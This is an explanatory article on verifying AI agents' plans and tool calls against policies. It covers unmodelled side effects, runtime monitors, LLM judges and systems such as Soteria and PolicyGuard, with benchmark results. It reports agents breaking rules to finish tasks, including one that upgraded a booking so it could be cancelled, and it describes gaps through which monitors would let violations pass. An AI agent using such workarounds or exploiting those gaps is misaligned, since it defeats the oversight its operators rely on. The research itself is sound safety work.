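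The hardest rules to formalise may be those that nobody wrote down. The telecom policy lets an agent add at most 2 GB of data to a customer's plan, but the correct amount in the benchmark is exactly 2 GB. Bhat and colleagues found gaps like this by looking at an agent's attempts at ten practice tasks. After they added the missing rules to the policy and regenerated the checks, the agent's score on other tasks rose from 42.1% to 71.1%. Experienced staff at a company may follow such rules without thinking, and an agent's mistakes may be the first sign that the rules exist.

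## What happens when an action has effects that nobody modelled?

Suppose the company in the database example runs its migration on the last Thursday evening of the month, while a payroll job is sending salary payments through the service that the agent is about to stop. Whoever wrote the domain model didn't know about this job, so none of the model's five facts covers it.

The agent proposes the better of the two valid plans, which stops the service before backing up. The middle column below shows the states the validator computes, and the last column shows what happens to payroll.

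| Step | State in the domain model | Payroll job |
|---|---|---|
| (initial state) | running, old schema | running, 120 of 300 people paid |
| stop service | stopped, old schema | interrupted |
| back up | stopped, old schema, backup | interrupted |
| migrate | stopped, new schema, backup | interrupted |
| start service | running, new schema, backup | still interrupted |

Every precondition holds, the last state contains the goal, and the plan obeys the rule about stopping first. The validator correctly accepts the plan, and a formally verified validator would too. But the next morning 180 people have no salary, and running the job again from the start could pay the other 120 twice. The interruption is an unmodelled effect, a real consequence of an action that the domain model leaves out. The validator's guarantee doesn't cover such effects because it assumes the domain model is accurate.

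### Why the omission doesn't show

In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to prove in logic that one person can get into conversation with another by looking up a phone number and dialling it. To complete the proof, they had to add the assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking in the phone book. This was an instance of the frame problem, which *The Frame Problem Today* (1987) defines as the problem of describing an action's effects without having to list everything that stays the same.

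The list can be long, because n actions and m facts make n × m pairs to consider. The migration example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs. The action changes the fact in 7 of them, so the other 13 each need a statement such as "backing up doesn't change the schema". An agent with 100 tools and 1,000 facts could need almost 100,000 such statements.

STRIPS and PDDL avoid the list by using the frame assumption McCarthy and Hayes suggested, that an action changes nothing beyond its stated effects. This saves the 13 statements, but it treats a fact the modeller forgot the same as one the modeller considered and left out. A reviewer of the "stop service" entry can't tell whether its author looked for dependent jobs and found none, or never looked.

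Adding only some of the missing information to the model can make its results more misleading. Suppose someone adds the fact "payroll running" to the initial state and a rule that it must stay true, but doesn't change the effects of "stop service". The validator then keeps "payroll running" true through all four steps and passes the plan. That pass wrongly indicates that payroll will keep running, whereas a pass from the original model didn't cover payroll at all. The validator rejects the plan only once the effects of "stop service" include the loss of "payroll running".

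Preconditions have a similar problem. McCarthy and Hayes noted that dialling won't lead to a conversation if the page with the number is missing, if someone has inked the number out, if the phone system is down or if the other person has suddenly fallen ill. A modeller can add a precondition for each of these, but anyone can think of more. McCarthy later called this the qualification problem. In the migration example, the agent shouldn't stop the service during payroll, but it also shouldn't stop it while a customer is paying or while an auditor is exporting the accounts.

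In 1969, McCarthy and Hayes proposed writing that dialling *normally* leads to a conversation, though they warned that the idea might prove useless. A program could then conclude that dialling will probably lead to a conversation, unless the program has been told of an obstacle such as a broken phone system. This lets an agent act without ruling out every conceivable obstacle, but its conclusion doesn't account for obstacles that nobody has told it about.

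The ramification problem concerns indirect effects. Stopping the service interrupts payroll only because payroll depends on the service, and the missing salary may then cause someone's rent payment to fail. The paycheck that travels with the briefcase is a simple case. A modeller can write a general law, such as "stopping a service interrupts every job that depends on it", instead of listing every indirect effect under every action. Some formal languages for describing actions support such laws. In one of them, called C, the modeller must state which facts persist by default, so forgetting to specify what happens to payroll would leave the question open. But the general law covers payroll only if the model lists payroll as a job that depends on the service.

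### Planning with an incomplete model

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) lists the qualification and ramification problems among the reasons nobody can describe an open environment perfectly. Another reason is that people use a system in places its designers didn't have in mind. For instance, a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea sucked in the hair of a woman asleep on the floor.

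Saisubramanian and colleagues classify side effects by properties that help explain why the payroll problem is so easy to miss. The problem is rare, because the job runs once a month, so dozens of earlier migrations may have gone well. The agent can't observe it. It also doesn't stop the agent from finishing its task, and they point out that side effects of this sort are hard to identify at design time. But it is avoidable, because the agent could wait, and partly reversible, because the company can pay people late.

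Saisubramanian and colleagues describe one method, from their earlier work, that gives the agent two objectives. The agent must do its task within a set allowance of the best possible result, and among the plans that achieve this, it picks the one with the smallest penalty for side effects. Suppose the migration takes 40 minutes and the company allows 25% more, or 10 minutes. If payroll will finish in eight minutes, the agent waits. If payroll needs another half hour, the agent interrupts it, because the task takes priority. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore consider the method unsuitable for safety-critical side effects. The agent also has to learn the penalties from feedback, which here would have to come from somebody who knows about payroll or from an earlier night when payroll failed.

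A different approach is to describe what people may want to do later, instead of what might go wrong. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) gives an agent extra reward for preserving its ability to perform future tasks. An agent that interrupts payroll loses reward if "finish paying salaries by midnight" is one of those tasks, but not if they all concern the website. The paper leaves the choice of future tasks to later work and suggests learning them from human feedback. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues brought a related idea to symbolic planning in 2022, defining side effects by how a plan affects other agents' ability to reach their goals. This can protect the payroll department only if the model includes the department and its goals.

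Nguyen, Sreedharan and Kambhampati instead let the modeller list preconditions and effects that an action *might* have, with a probability for each. With k such entries there are 2ᵏ possible complete models, and a plan's robustness is the total probability of the models in which it works. Suppose the company suspects that stopping the service interrupts payroll (10%) and a nightly stock update (20%). If these possibilities are independent and both jobs have to finish, a plan that stops the service immediately has a robustness of 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, while one that waits for payroll first has 80%. A planner can choose the more cautious plan without knowing whether the suspicions are correct, but it can't account for an interruption that nobody suspects.

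Sometimes people leave effects out on purpose. Programs that plan under uncertainty often use reduced models, which ignore some outcomes to save time. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (2019) criticises existing methods for not accounting for how risky the ignored outcomes are. It proposes a portfolio of reduced models, so that a planner can keep more outcomes in some situations than in others. It leaves identifying the risks automatically to future work.

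Some recent systems require less detail about each tool. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) gives every tool a declaration of whether it reads, writes or destroys something, whether repeating it is harmless, and which resources it uses. A program can then check a record of tool calls without a language-model judge. These declarations could also reveal conflicts that nobody has thought about. If "stop service" is declared to change the web service and payroll is declared to use it, a program can find the clash. A hundred tools would need 100 declarations, whereas considering every pair by hand would take 4,950 comparisons.

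The declarations of tools' side effects still have to be complete. *SPECMEM* (2026) simulates a system that saves time by running an agent's likely next tool call before the agent has confirmed it. When the system did this only for tools declared free of irreversible side effects, it caused no harm. In each stream of 400 calls, it ran about 214 safe calls early and held back about 41 risky ones that it had predicted correctly. *SPECMEM* acknowledges that the absence of harm is true by construction. The system would also run a tool early if nobody had declared its irreversible side effect.

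### Comparing what happened with what should have happened

An unmodelled effect may become visible once the agent starts to act. Petruzzellis, Cornelio and Lio (2025), in *Hierarchical Planning for Complex Tasks with Knowledge Graph-RAG and Symbolic Verification*, built a system for a simulated kitchen robot that looks for such surprises after every action:

1. A language model splits a task such as "serve wine" into subtasks and then into basic actions such as "pick up the bottle".
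2. A validator simulates the plan, using preconditions and effects that people wrote for each basic action, and the language model corrects any faults.
3. The robot carries out one action. Its camera image becomes a list of facts about the objects in view.
4. The validator compares these facts with the state it expected. If they differ, it reports a failure, and the system can try to recover.

Comparing the expected state with the camera image can reveal a failed action. If the robot should be holding a tomato but the camera shows the tomato on the counter, for example, the grasp has failed. Even correct plans need this check, because the simulator carried out only about 95% of their actions. The paper's main results are about plan quality and don't show how many failures the comparison catches.

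The frame assumption, that nothing changes except what the domain model specifies, hides unmodelled effects before execution, but a program can test it during execution by comparing the predicted changes with the actual ones. Suppose a monitor lists every job on the company's server before and after the agent stops the service. According to the domain model, only the service should disappear from the list. If payroll has disappeared too, the monitor can report it, even though the model contains no facts about payroll.

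This works only if the monitor observes more than the domain model describes. The monitor also has to handle ordinary changes. Jobs on a busy server start and finish all the time, and reporting each one will soon annoy the people who read the reports.

The main limitation is that the monitor detects that payroll has gone only after the agent has interrupted it. The warning still lets the agent pause before it migrates the database, and the payroll job may be able to resume on the old schema. But the PocketOS deletion took a single call, so there was no later step to stop. Checks during execution therefore protect best when harm builds up over several steps or when the agent takes its reversible steps first.

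The company could also rehearse the plan on a copy of its system, where mistakes do no damage. That would reveal the problem if the copy included a payroll job, but people who don't know about the job are unlikely to copy it.

### Can a language model name the missing effects?

Language models are trained on descriptions of many companies' computer systems, so if someone asks one what stopping a web service at the end of the month might interrupt, its answer may well include payroll. That person can then check the list of scheduled jobs and, if the suggestion is right, add the effect to the domain model. This is a better use of a judge than having it object to a single plan, because the validator will apply the new effect to every later plan.

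In *Software World Models*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the payroll case. A coding agent changes one piece of software and its own tests pass, but the change may break other components that depend on it. The researchers made changes in systems they could reset, recorded what broke, and trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the results. The model then had to list the components at risk from a new change and choose which to fix in advance.

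| Systems | Affected components listed | Components left broken per task | Preventive fixes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, before training | 44% | 0.60 | 1.6 |
| Artificial, after training | 59% | 0.36 | 1.7 |
| Real libraries, before training | 28% | 0.39 | 8.0 |
| Real libraries, after training | 50% | 0.31 | 5.2 |

The last column follows from the scoring formula, 1 − 0.25 × (components left broken) − 0.05 × (fixes + 1), assuming that the formula applies to both kinds of system. The main results don't include this column.

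After training, the model still missed 41% of the affected components in the artificial systems and half of those in the real libraries. It also seems to have raised many false alarms. It left 0.31 components broken per task in the real libraries, so if that was half of those affected, only about 0.6 per task were at risk, yet it made about five fixes. This estimate is rough because the percentages are averages over tasks of different sizes. Both problems were worse before training, when the model missed more components and made more fixes.

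The results were worst for the failures most like the payroll problem, those caused by dependencies missing from the records. Su and colleagues compared the trained model with a simple method that marks every component reachable through recorded dependencies. They scored both with F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for perfect predictions. Over all failures in the artificial systems, the model scored 0.571 and the simple method 0.431. For failures caused by missing dependencies, the model scored 0.304 against 0.189 in artificial systems, and 0.198 against 0.137 in real libraries. The simple method did better where the records were complete. A company with good dependency records should therefore use them, and ask a language model about dependencies the records might lack.

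These results come from a very small model and concern changes to code. A frontier model knows far more about how companies work and would probably do better. But knowledge alone may not be enough, since even the best planner in the robot experiment described earlier often produced dangerous plans.

Missing information also causes errors that no model can avoid, however capable it is. Suppose 30% of companies with identical domain models and migration plans run payroll through the service. A checker that sees only the domain model and the plan can't tell which ones do. Its best guess for every company is that there's no payroll job, and it will be wrong 30% of the time. Su and colleagues make this argument about predictions based on recorded dependencies, and it applies equally to a judge that reads only the plan. More information can reduce these errors. In the real libraries, showing the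 model how each component used the changed code raised its score on unrecorded dependencies from 0.142 to 0.198.

Even an unreliable warning can be worth acting on. Su and colleagues derive a rule for this from three costs: acting in advance, checking, and the damage if nobody acts. Say that postponing the migration costs £200, a failed payroll costs £10,000, and looking at the job list costs £5. If β is the probability that the migration will interrupt payroll, then:

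- Without a check, postponing is worthwhile if β > 200 / 10,000, or 2%.
- The check is worthwhile if 5 + 200β is less than both 200 and 10,000β, which is true for any β between about 0.05% and 97.5%.

So someone should look at the job list even if the language model assigns a very low probability to a clash. Su and colleagues found that when checks took little effort, checking every component could work better than relying on the model's predictions. But the rule requires a β for each component, so payroll must already be on the list of components. Experiments can reveal unlisted dependencies. When Su and colleagues concentrated their trials on components that had already behaved differently from the records, 24% of the trials exposed an unrecorded dependency, compared with 16% when they chose at random.

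### Could anyone model enough of the world?

Researchers disagree about how much formal models can cover, in areas well beyond database migrations. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that powerful AI systems should act only after a verifier has checked their outputs against a model of the world and a safety specification, which is how a plan validator works on a much smaller scale. Their definition requires the world model to cover all potential future effects that matter to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where feasible. The company's model fails this standard because it leaves out payroll.

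"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models formally verified against the laws of physics rank higher still. For systems that involve people or the economy, the paper accepts that it may be impossible to write an accurate enough model by hand, and suggests that AI could generate one.

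Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model by saying that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that passes the check is safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 0.1%, that lower bound is 99.6% for a four-step migration and 37% for a plan with 1,000 steps. However, ε is difficult to justify. A company that doesn't know its payroll job exists has no reason to allow for it, and will probably set ε too low.

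Another way to include uncertainty is to list a range of possibilities and require the plan to be safe in all of them. Nora Ammann, one of the paper's co-authors, defends this approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the exact temperature. For the migration, the cautious assumption would be that unknown jobs may be using the service and that stopping it interrupts them all. This assumption covers the payroll job even if nobody knows it exists.

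But a rule against interrupting jobs would then block every plan that stops the service. One critic, commenting on Ammann's reply, called it "risible" to claim that such cautious models can be both correct and informative enough to be useful. In the migration example, the agent can avoid this problem by querying the server for connected jobs and stopping the service only when there are none. The cautious assumption is useful here because the agent can check it reliably. It would be much less useful for effects on people, and another commenter asked how anyone could build a cautious model of human psychology.

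Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in his 2024 talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time directly working out what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson reaches a similar conclusion in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) and is extremely sceptical that such methods will provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

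Hatfield-Dodds's main example is a proposal that machines for making DNA should have to prove that each sequence is safe. He argues that this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Steve Omohundro, who made the proposal with Max Tegmark, answers that the machine would only have to check each sequence against a list approved by a biosafety board. That is far more feasible, but the board would have to decide which sequences are safe. Ammann suggests a broader test that would block any virus with a protein that might help it enter a human cell. She concedes that it would also block some useful gene therapies, so here too caution leads to false rejections.

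Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case accurate world models must be possible. This may be true of an AI that deliberately escapes human control, but an agent can interrupt a company's payroll by accident without having an accurate model of the company. People might also be unable to inspect the model that makes an AI capable, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that there may be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

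Their other, stronger reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. A judge's approval of the migration also rests on the assumption that nothing important depends on the service, and the approval may not mention it. Still, a formal model makes explicit only the assumptions that someone wrote down. The presumption that an action changes nothing beyond its listed effects is built into the planning language, so the company's file has no line about payroll for a reader to question.

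The two sides are closer on where to use these methods. Ammann doesn't think they suit chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do, and recommends them for areas with well-understood science, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She also recommends a runtime monitor that switches to a more cautious mode when observations don't match the model. The critic who commented on her reply liked the monitor but thought a real guarantee would make it pointless. But the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and the monitor tests whether it is. The critic's point works better as an objection to the word "guaranteed", which a commenter who works on the approach also considered misleading.

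The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has put £59 million into this research. In 2026 it cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA attributes the change to the rapid progress of AI, so it isn't evidence that the world models failed, but it means fewer projects will test whether people can build adequate models outside software. In the programme's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will increasingly rest on the specifications and assumptions, and people will need better tools for auditing them.

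*Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reports that the success rate of automatic program verification rose from 68% to 96% in a year, and that AI can write code together with a proof of its correctness in 82% of attempts in Dafny and 27% in Lean. The company could soon have a proof that its migration script does exactly what the specification requires, but the proof would cover effects on payroll only if the specification did.

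Finding out what belongs in the specification takes longer. To model the supply chains of drug companies, one team in ARIA's programme interviewed more than 80 people who work in them. A few such interviews, including one with the person who runs payroll, might have saved the migration.

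## Do stricter checks lead to more tasks completed safely?

If a monitor stops an agent from interrupting payroll, everyone gets their salary on time, but the database still needs migrating. Blocking an action can prevent harm, but it doesn't finish the task. Experiments therefore need to measure both:

- The success rate is the share of tasks in which the agent reaches the right outcome, even if it broke a rule on the way.
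- The safe success rate is the share in which it reaches the right outcome and breaks no rule.
- Conformance is the share in which it breaks no rule, whether or not it finishes the task.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. Without a check, it completes 60 of them but takes one forbidden action in 50 of those 60. It fails the other 40 without breaking a rule. Adding a check blocks 45 of the 50 forbidden actions. The agent finds a permitted way to finish 4 of those 45 tasks and gives up on the other 41.

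| Measure | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 60% | 19% |
| Safe success rate | 10% | 14% |
| Conformance | 50% | 95% |

The check stops 90% of the violations and nearly doubles conformance, but safe success rises by only four percentage points because the agent rarely recovers after being blocked. If it recovered in 40 of the 45 tasks, safe success would reach 50%.

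An agent doesn't always need to recover after a check blocks its action. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, mixes tasks in which the agent should make a change with tasks in which it should refuse one. When refusal is correct, blocking the change may be enough for the task to succeed, provided the agent doesn't then find another forbidden route. A check can therefore raise the success rate without helping the agent complete the changes it should make.

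### A judge that blocked a lot and changed little

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in 2,970 simulated conversations on τ-bench. In the simplest setup, the agent's tool calls ran without a check. In the strictest, the same model served as a planner, an actor that proposed each step, and a judge that compared the step with the policy. The actor could revise a rejected proposal, but after three rejections the last proposal was carried out anyway.

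| Model and domain | Success, without → with judge | Safe success, without → with judge | Tokens used with judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 2.8 times as many |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% | 2.6 times as many |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% | 2.2 times as many |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% | 2.0 times as many |

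The judge intercepted up to 94% of the forbidden actions, but the share of tasks completed safely stayed under 5% in most settings. Agents often reached their goals by breaking the rules. The "tax" in the title refers to the extra tokens (the units of text that models process), though the planner uses some of them.

Safe success was close to zero without a judge. Adding one didn't lower it in any of the four settings, but didn't raise it much either. These figures don't support Dantas and colleagues' summary of the result, which is that enforcement reduces safe success.

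The rule about three rejections explains little of this, because it took effect in fewer than 1.5% of the conversations with a judge. A mismatch between the judge's standards and those of the researchers' audit may explain more. The judge's instructions required it to approve some kinds of call that the audit could later count as violations, so the audit could still find violations in a conversation even though the judge blocked 94% of what it was looking for.

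None of these results measure formal checking, because the judge was a language model. It was also the same model as the agent, so it could share the agent's mistakes. Both models tested were weak at the tasks, completing less than 30% of them even when nothing blocked them.

### How Soteria plans around the rules

A monitor that only blocks actions can leave an agent stuck. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tries to solve this recovery problem by having the agent write a plan first. The system proves what it can about the plan, then uses it to guide the agent after a block.

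As in other rule-based systems, a language model drafts formal rules from the policy and people correct them, which took a few hours for each benchmark. The plans are branching state machines, unlike the fixed sequences that VAL checks. Each state is a stage of the task, and each transition leads to the next stage, usually through a tool call. Conditions on the transitions determine which one the agent should take.

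In the paper's simplified example, a passenger may cancel a reservation within 24 hours of booking, and only if they haven't yet flown any part of it. The agent proposes this plan:

1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate the hours since booking.
3. If the answer is 24 or less, cancel. If it is more than 24, refuse.

Before the agent calls any tool, the program verifier Dafny tries to prove three properties:

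- **Tool contracts:** every call meets the preconditions of its tool.
- **Progress:** the plan can't get stuck. Here the two conditions in step 3 cover every possible number of hours. If the second said "more than 25", a booking made 24 and a half hours ago would leave the agent with no next step.
- **Policy compliance:** every route through the plan obeys every rule. This plan fails, because it never checks whether the passenger has flown.

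Dafny tests the last property by keeping a numbered log of the calls along each route. The rule becomes a statement that every cancellation in the log has an earlier entry, for the same reservation, in which a check found no flown segments. The route that ends in a cancellation has no such entry, so the proof fails and the agent gets an error report that identifies the rule. The agent can revise the plan up to eight times.

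Dafny assumes only what each tool's contract guarantees, instead of starting from a known state as VAL does, so it covers all possible results at once. The check can therefore run before the agent has looked anything up, but the proof holds only if the contracts are accurate. The method also doesn't allow plans with loops.

Long plans are harder to get right, so Soteria keeps a library of verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancelling and refunding. The agent can use each sub-plan like a single tool. With the library, 65 of 68 plans passed all the proofs within the allowed attempts, compared with 38 of 60 without it.

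The agent sees the plan as a flowchart that shrinks as results come in. Except in a strict mode, it may also make calls outside the plan, for example if the customer asks about a second reservation. A runtime monitor therefore adds each proposed call to the record so far and blocks the call if the longer record would break a rule. After a block, the agent sees the reason and the routes that remain open in the plan. If some proofs failed, the agent works from the best plan it has, with warnings about the unproved rules.

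In a conversation with a customer, Soteria writes a new plan at each turn. Checking even a short plan can catch violations that blocking individual calls can't. For example, if a rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, no single call breaks the rule, so the monitor has nothing to block. But the proof fails unless every path through the plan includes the read.

### Soteria against a judge and two rule monitors

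He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 from the airline, 114 from the shop and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs involving files, documents and terminals. They used four models and compared Soteria with an LLM judge built in NeMo Guardrails, with two rule monitors, AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts (ABC), and with using no check at all. The table gives the results for the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6.

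| Check | Airline: safe success / conformance | Shop: safe success / conformance | Toolathlon: safe success / conformance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% / 82% | 47% / 88% | 12% / 56% |
| LLM judge | 54% / 82% | 39% / 87% | 9% / 70% |
| AgentSpec | 56% / 86% | 38% / 89% | 9% / 47% |
| ABC | 50% / 84% | 30% / 89% | 5% / 65% |
| Soteria | 88% / 100% | 90% / 100% | 19% / 100% |

Soteria had the highest safe success rate with every model on every benchmark. Its largest gain was in the shop, but blocking had little to do with it. Without a check, Opus completed only 53.5% of the shop tasks, safely or unsafely. It often gathered all the information it needed and then passed the customer to a human, and it made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that called for one. Soteria gave Opus plans that specified which change to make and when.

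On Toolathlon, Opus completed fewer tasks under stricter checking, 18.6% with Soteria compared with 30.2% without a check. The share it completed safely still rose, because it had broken a rule in more than half of the tasks it completed without a check.

These results come from one attempt at each task. He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three revisions of each plan instead of eight to save money. Soteria averaged 50.8% safe success and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. The gap in the main test was ten points. For this model, the evidence that Soteria completes more tasks safely than a good rule monitor is weak, though Soteria clearly beat the judge and the unchecked agent.

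Soteria's components contributed very unequally. He and colleagues added them one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: safe success | Violations | Gemini 3 Flash: safe success | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without proofs | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| With proofs | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| With sub-plans too | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| With the runtime monitor too | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

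Proving plans correct in advance cut violations only from 13 to 10 and from 27 to 24, probably partly because a proof covers the plan and the agent can depart from it. With sub-plans, nearly all of GPT-5.4-mini's plans were proved correct, yet the version without a monitor still had 12 violations.

The monitor made the biggest difference. Gemini completed 62% of the tasks both before and after He and colleagues added it, but the share of those successes that involved a violation fell from more than a third to none. Sah and colleagues hardly ever saw this kind of recovery. The plan may have made it possible, but He and colleagues didn't test their monitor without one.

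Soteria costs more on conversations because it plans again at every turn. With Opus, an airline task cost $0.80 on average with Soteria and $0.32 without a check, or about $0.90 and $0.61 per safely completed task. On Toolathlon, where one plan lasts for the whole task, Soteria was cheaper, at $0.43 per attempt compared with $0.97, or about $2.30 per safely completed task compared with $8.40. Planning usually added between half a second and three seconds to each turn.

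### What does 100% conformance mean?

Soteria's monitor enforces 24 rules for the airline, 33 for the shop and 41 for Toolathlon. He et al. scored conformance against the same rules, correcting some and adding others while auditing the results. A monitor that blocks every rule-breaking call will score at or near 100% on those rules almost by construction. The score confirms that the monitor works, but it can't show whether the rules omit or misstate a policy clause.

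The published rules leave gaps. The policy requires the agent to get the customer's approval before changing a booking, but none of the 24 airline rules does. The rules cover only tool calls, so an agent that cancels a flight without asking can still count as fully conformant. The airline pays $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, but the published formula accepts either amount in either case, so a $100 payment for a delay would pass.

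Another gap affects one of He and colleagues' own examples of a violation, in which an unchecked agent upgraded a passenger to business class to make the reservation eligible for cancellation, then cancelled it. They say the policy doesn't permit this workaround. But their cancellation rule accepts any business-class reservation, so the monitor would apparently have allowed the workaround if the agent had also checked that the passenger hadn't flown.

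However, some of the rules go beyond preventing harm. For example, an agent breaks one if it writes a file without first listing the folder. So some of the other systems' violations would not have mattered to a user.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that checks agents' tool calls against 45 rules written in Lean. The monitor let through no call that the rules forbid, while agents without it made at least 33 such calls. To look for violations that the rules missed, the researchers had an LLM judge read the conversations against the full written policy. The judge flagged 9.7% of conversations without the monitor and 5.6% to 6.5% with it. Some of those flags may be false alarms, since the judge couldn't see all the evidence that the monitor used, but conversations with no forbidden calls can evidently still show signs of a violation.

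### PolicyGuard, a judge that reads the conversation

In *POLICYGUARD*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) found 43 separate requirements in the airline policy. They classified 19 of these as depending at least partly on what the agent and the customer said to each other, so a check that sees only the tool call can't fully test them.

PolicyGuard is an LLM judge that runs only when the agent is about to change data. It reads the conversation, the policy and a checklist that another language model wrote in advance for the tool being called. It has instructions to trust tool results over the customer's claims. If it blocks a call, it tells the agent what is missing, such as an offer of travel insurance.

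Kang and colleagues ran each of the 50 airline tasks four times and counted a task as completed only if all four attempts succeeded, which tests reliability. The judge was always the same model as the agent. For comparison, they used ToolGuard, a set of compiled checks that can query the database but can't read the conversation.

| Agent | No check | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuard's added cost | Added time per task |
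|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% | 21% | 13 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% | 7% | 19 seconds |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% | 7% | 45 seconds |

PolicyGuard added 15 reliably solved tasks across the three agents, and 13 of them were tasks the agent should refuse. With PolicyGuard, every agent reached 100% on refusal tasks. On tasks that required a change, GPT-5.4 and Gemini were no more reliable than before, and Sonnet gained two tasks. So this judge mostly helped agents refuse, without making them worse at other tasks. In the shop and telecom domains, where Kang and colleagues tested only GPT-5.4, it added one task each.

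The running cost is far below the verifier tax because the judge made only one or two checks per task. The delay is more noticeable. Using GPT-5.4-mini to judge GPT-5.4 removed nearly all of the delay, but reliability fell from 58% to 52%.

These are ordinary success rates, so they can include tasks with violations. Kang and colleagues measured one kind of violation, in which the agent made a change after skipping a required look-up. PolicyGuard reduced the share of changes made this way from 14.7% to 4.2% for Sonnet, but only from 33.8% to 29.1% for GPT-5.4.

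The judge was sometimes too lenient and sometimes too strict. It once accepted the agent's statement that a gift card with $200 on it covered a payment, and the airline's system then refused the card for lack of funds. In another case, a customer wrote "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment", but the judge blocked the change because the reply wasn't the single word "yes".

PolicyGuard also casts doubt on Soteria's comparison with an LLM judge. He and colleagues write that this judge received the proposed action and the policy, but they don't mention the conversation. The judge lowered safe success in the shop for all four models. When Kang and colleagues hid the conversation from a version of their judge that had no checklist, success on tasks that required a change fell from 26% to zero. Without the conversation, a judge can't confirm that the customer agreed to an action, so it is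 reasonable for it to block every action that requires agreement. Nobody has yet compared Soteria with a judge that reads the conversation.

### When does a block help?

Stricter checks raise success on one condition, among others, that the tools don't already enforce the policy. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) added four short hand-written checks to the airline's tools, which otherwise carry out many forbidden changes. Success with the older GPT-4o-mini rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A wrong cancellation leaves the final database incorrect, so blocking it gave the agent another chance to get the task right. Such checks added little in the shop, where the tools themselves reject many forbidden calls. Yu and colleagues found a similar split with NOMOS, which raised success for the airline but, if anything, slightly lowered it in the shop.

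Nearly all of the airline gain came from a single check on cancellations, which was right all 161 times it blocked a call. Another of the four checks was right only 5% of the time. Adding more checks therefore doesn't always help, and each one has to be measured separately.

The agent also needs to receive the reason a call failed. In Sankar and colleagues' experiments with five Qwen models, average success was 72.7% without the monitor. With the monitor, it was 68.9% when the feedback stated only that the call had not gone through, and 70.9% when the feedback named the broken rule and included a hint. The drop from 72.7% to 70.9% wasn't statistically significant.

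An explanation doesn't help when the rules forbid what the task requires. Sankar and colleagues also tested their monitor against attempts to manipulate the agent, in sessions where it could read data but not change it. With the monitor, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many of those tasks involved changing data.

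### How strong is the evidence?

Dantas and colleagues graded the main claims from their 38 studies using GRADE, a system from medical research. Each claim started at High and dropped one level for each of four possible weaknesses: limitations in the studies, conflicting results, test conditions far from real use, and too little data. Seven of the nine claims ended at Very Low, the bottom grade, which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one, though the effect may still exist.

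The verifier tax is one of the seven, since it rests on a single study. Another is the claim that enforcing temporal-logic rules at runtime achieves 100% conformance in closed domains, which rests on two studies, one of which tested AgentSpec. In He and colleagues' experiments, AgentSpec's conformance ranged from 46.5% to 93.0%. They had translated their own rules into its format, and its developers might have done better, but the gap shows how much such a figure depends on who writes the rules and measures conformance.

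The review's main search ended in May 2026, so it didn't grade PolicyGuard or Soteria, but both have some of the same weaknesses. He and colleagues repeated their test for only one model on one benchmark. Kang and colleagues repeated all of their tests. In their pooled airline results, the gain was statistically significant overall and on refusals, but not on tasks that require a change. Reddy and colleagues have the best replication. They found a gain of 12.4 points in their first set of runs and 12.3 in a second set of 750, though only for one old model.

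These studies are also not fully independent. All of them use versions of the same simulated airline, most add the same shop, and language models play the customers. A weakness in the airline's policy or scoring could therefore affect all of them.
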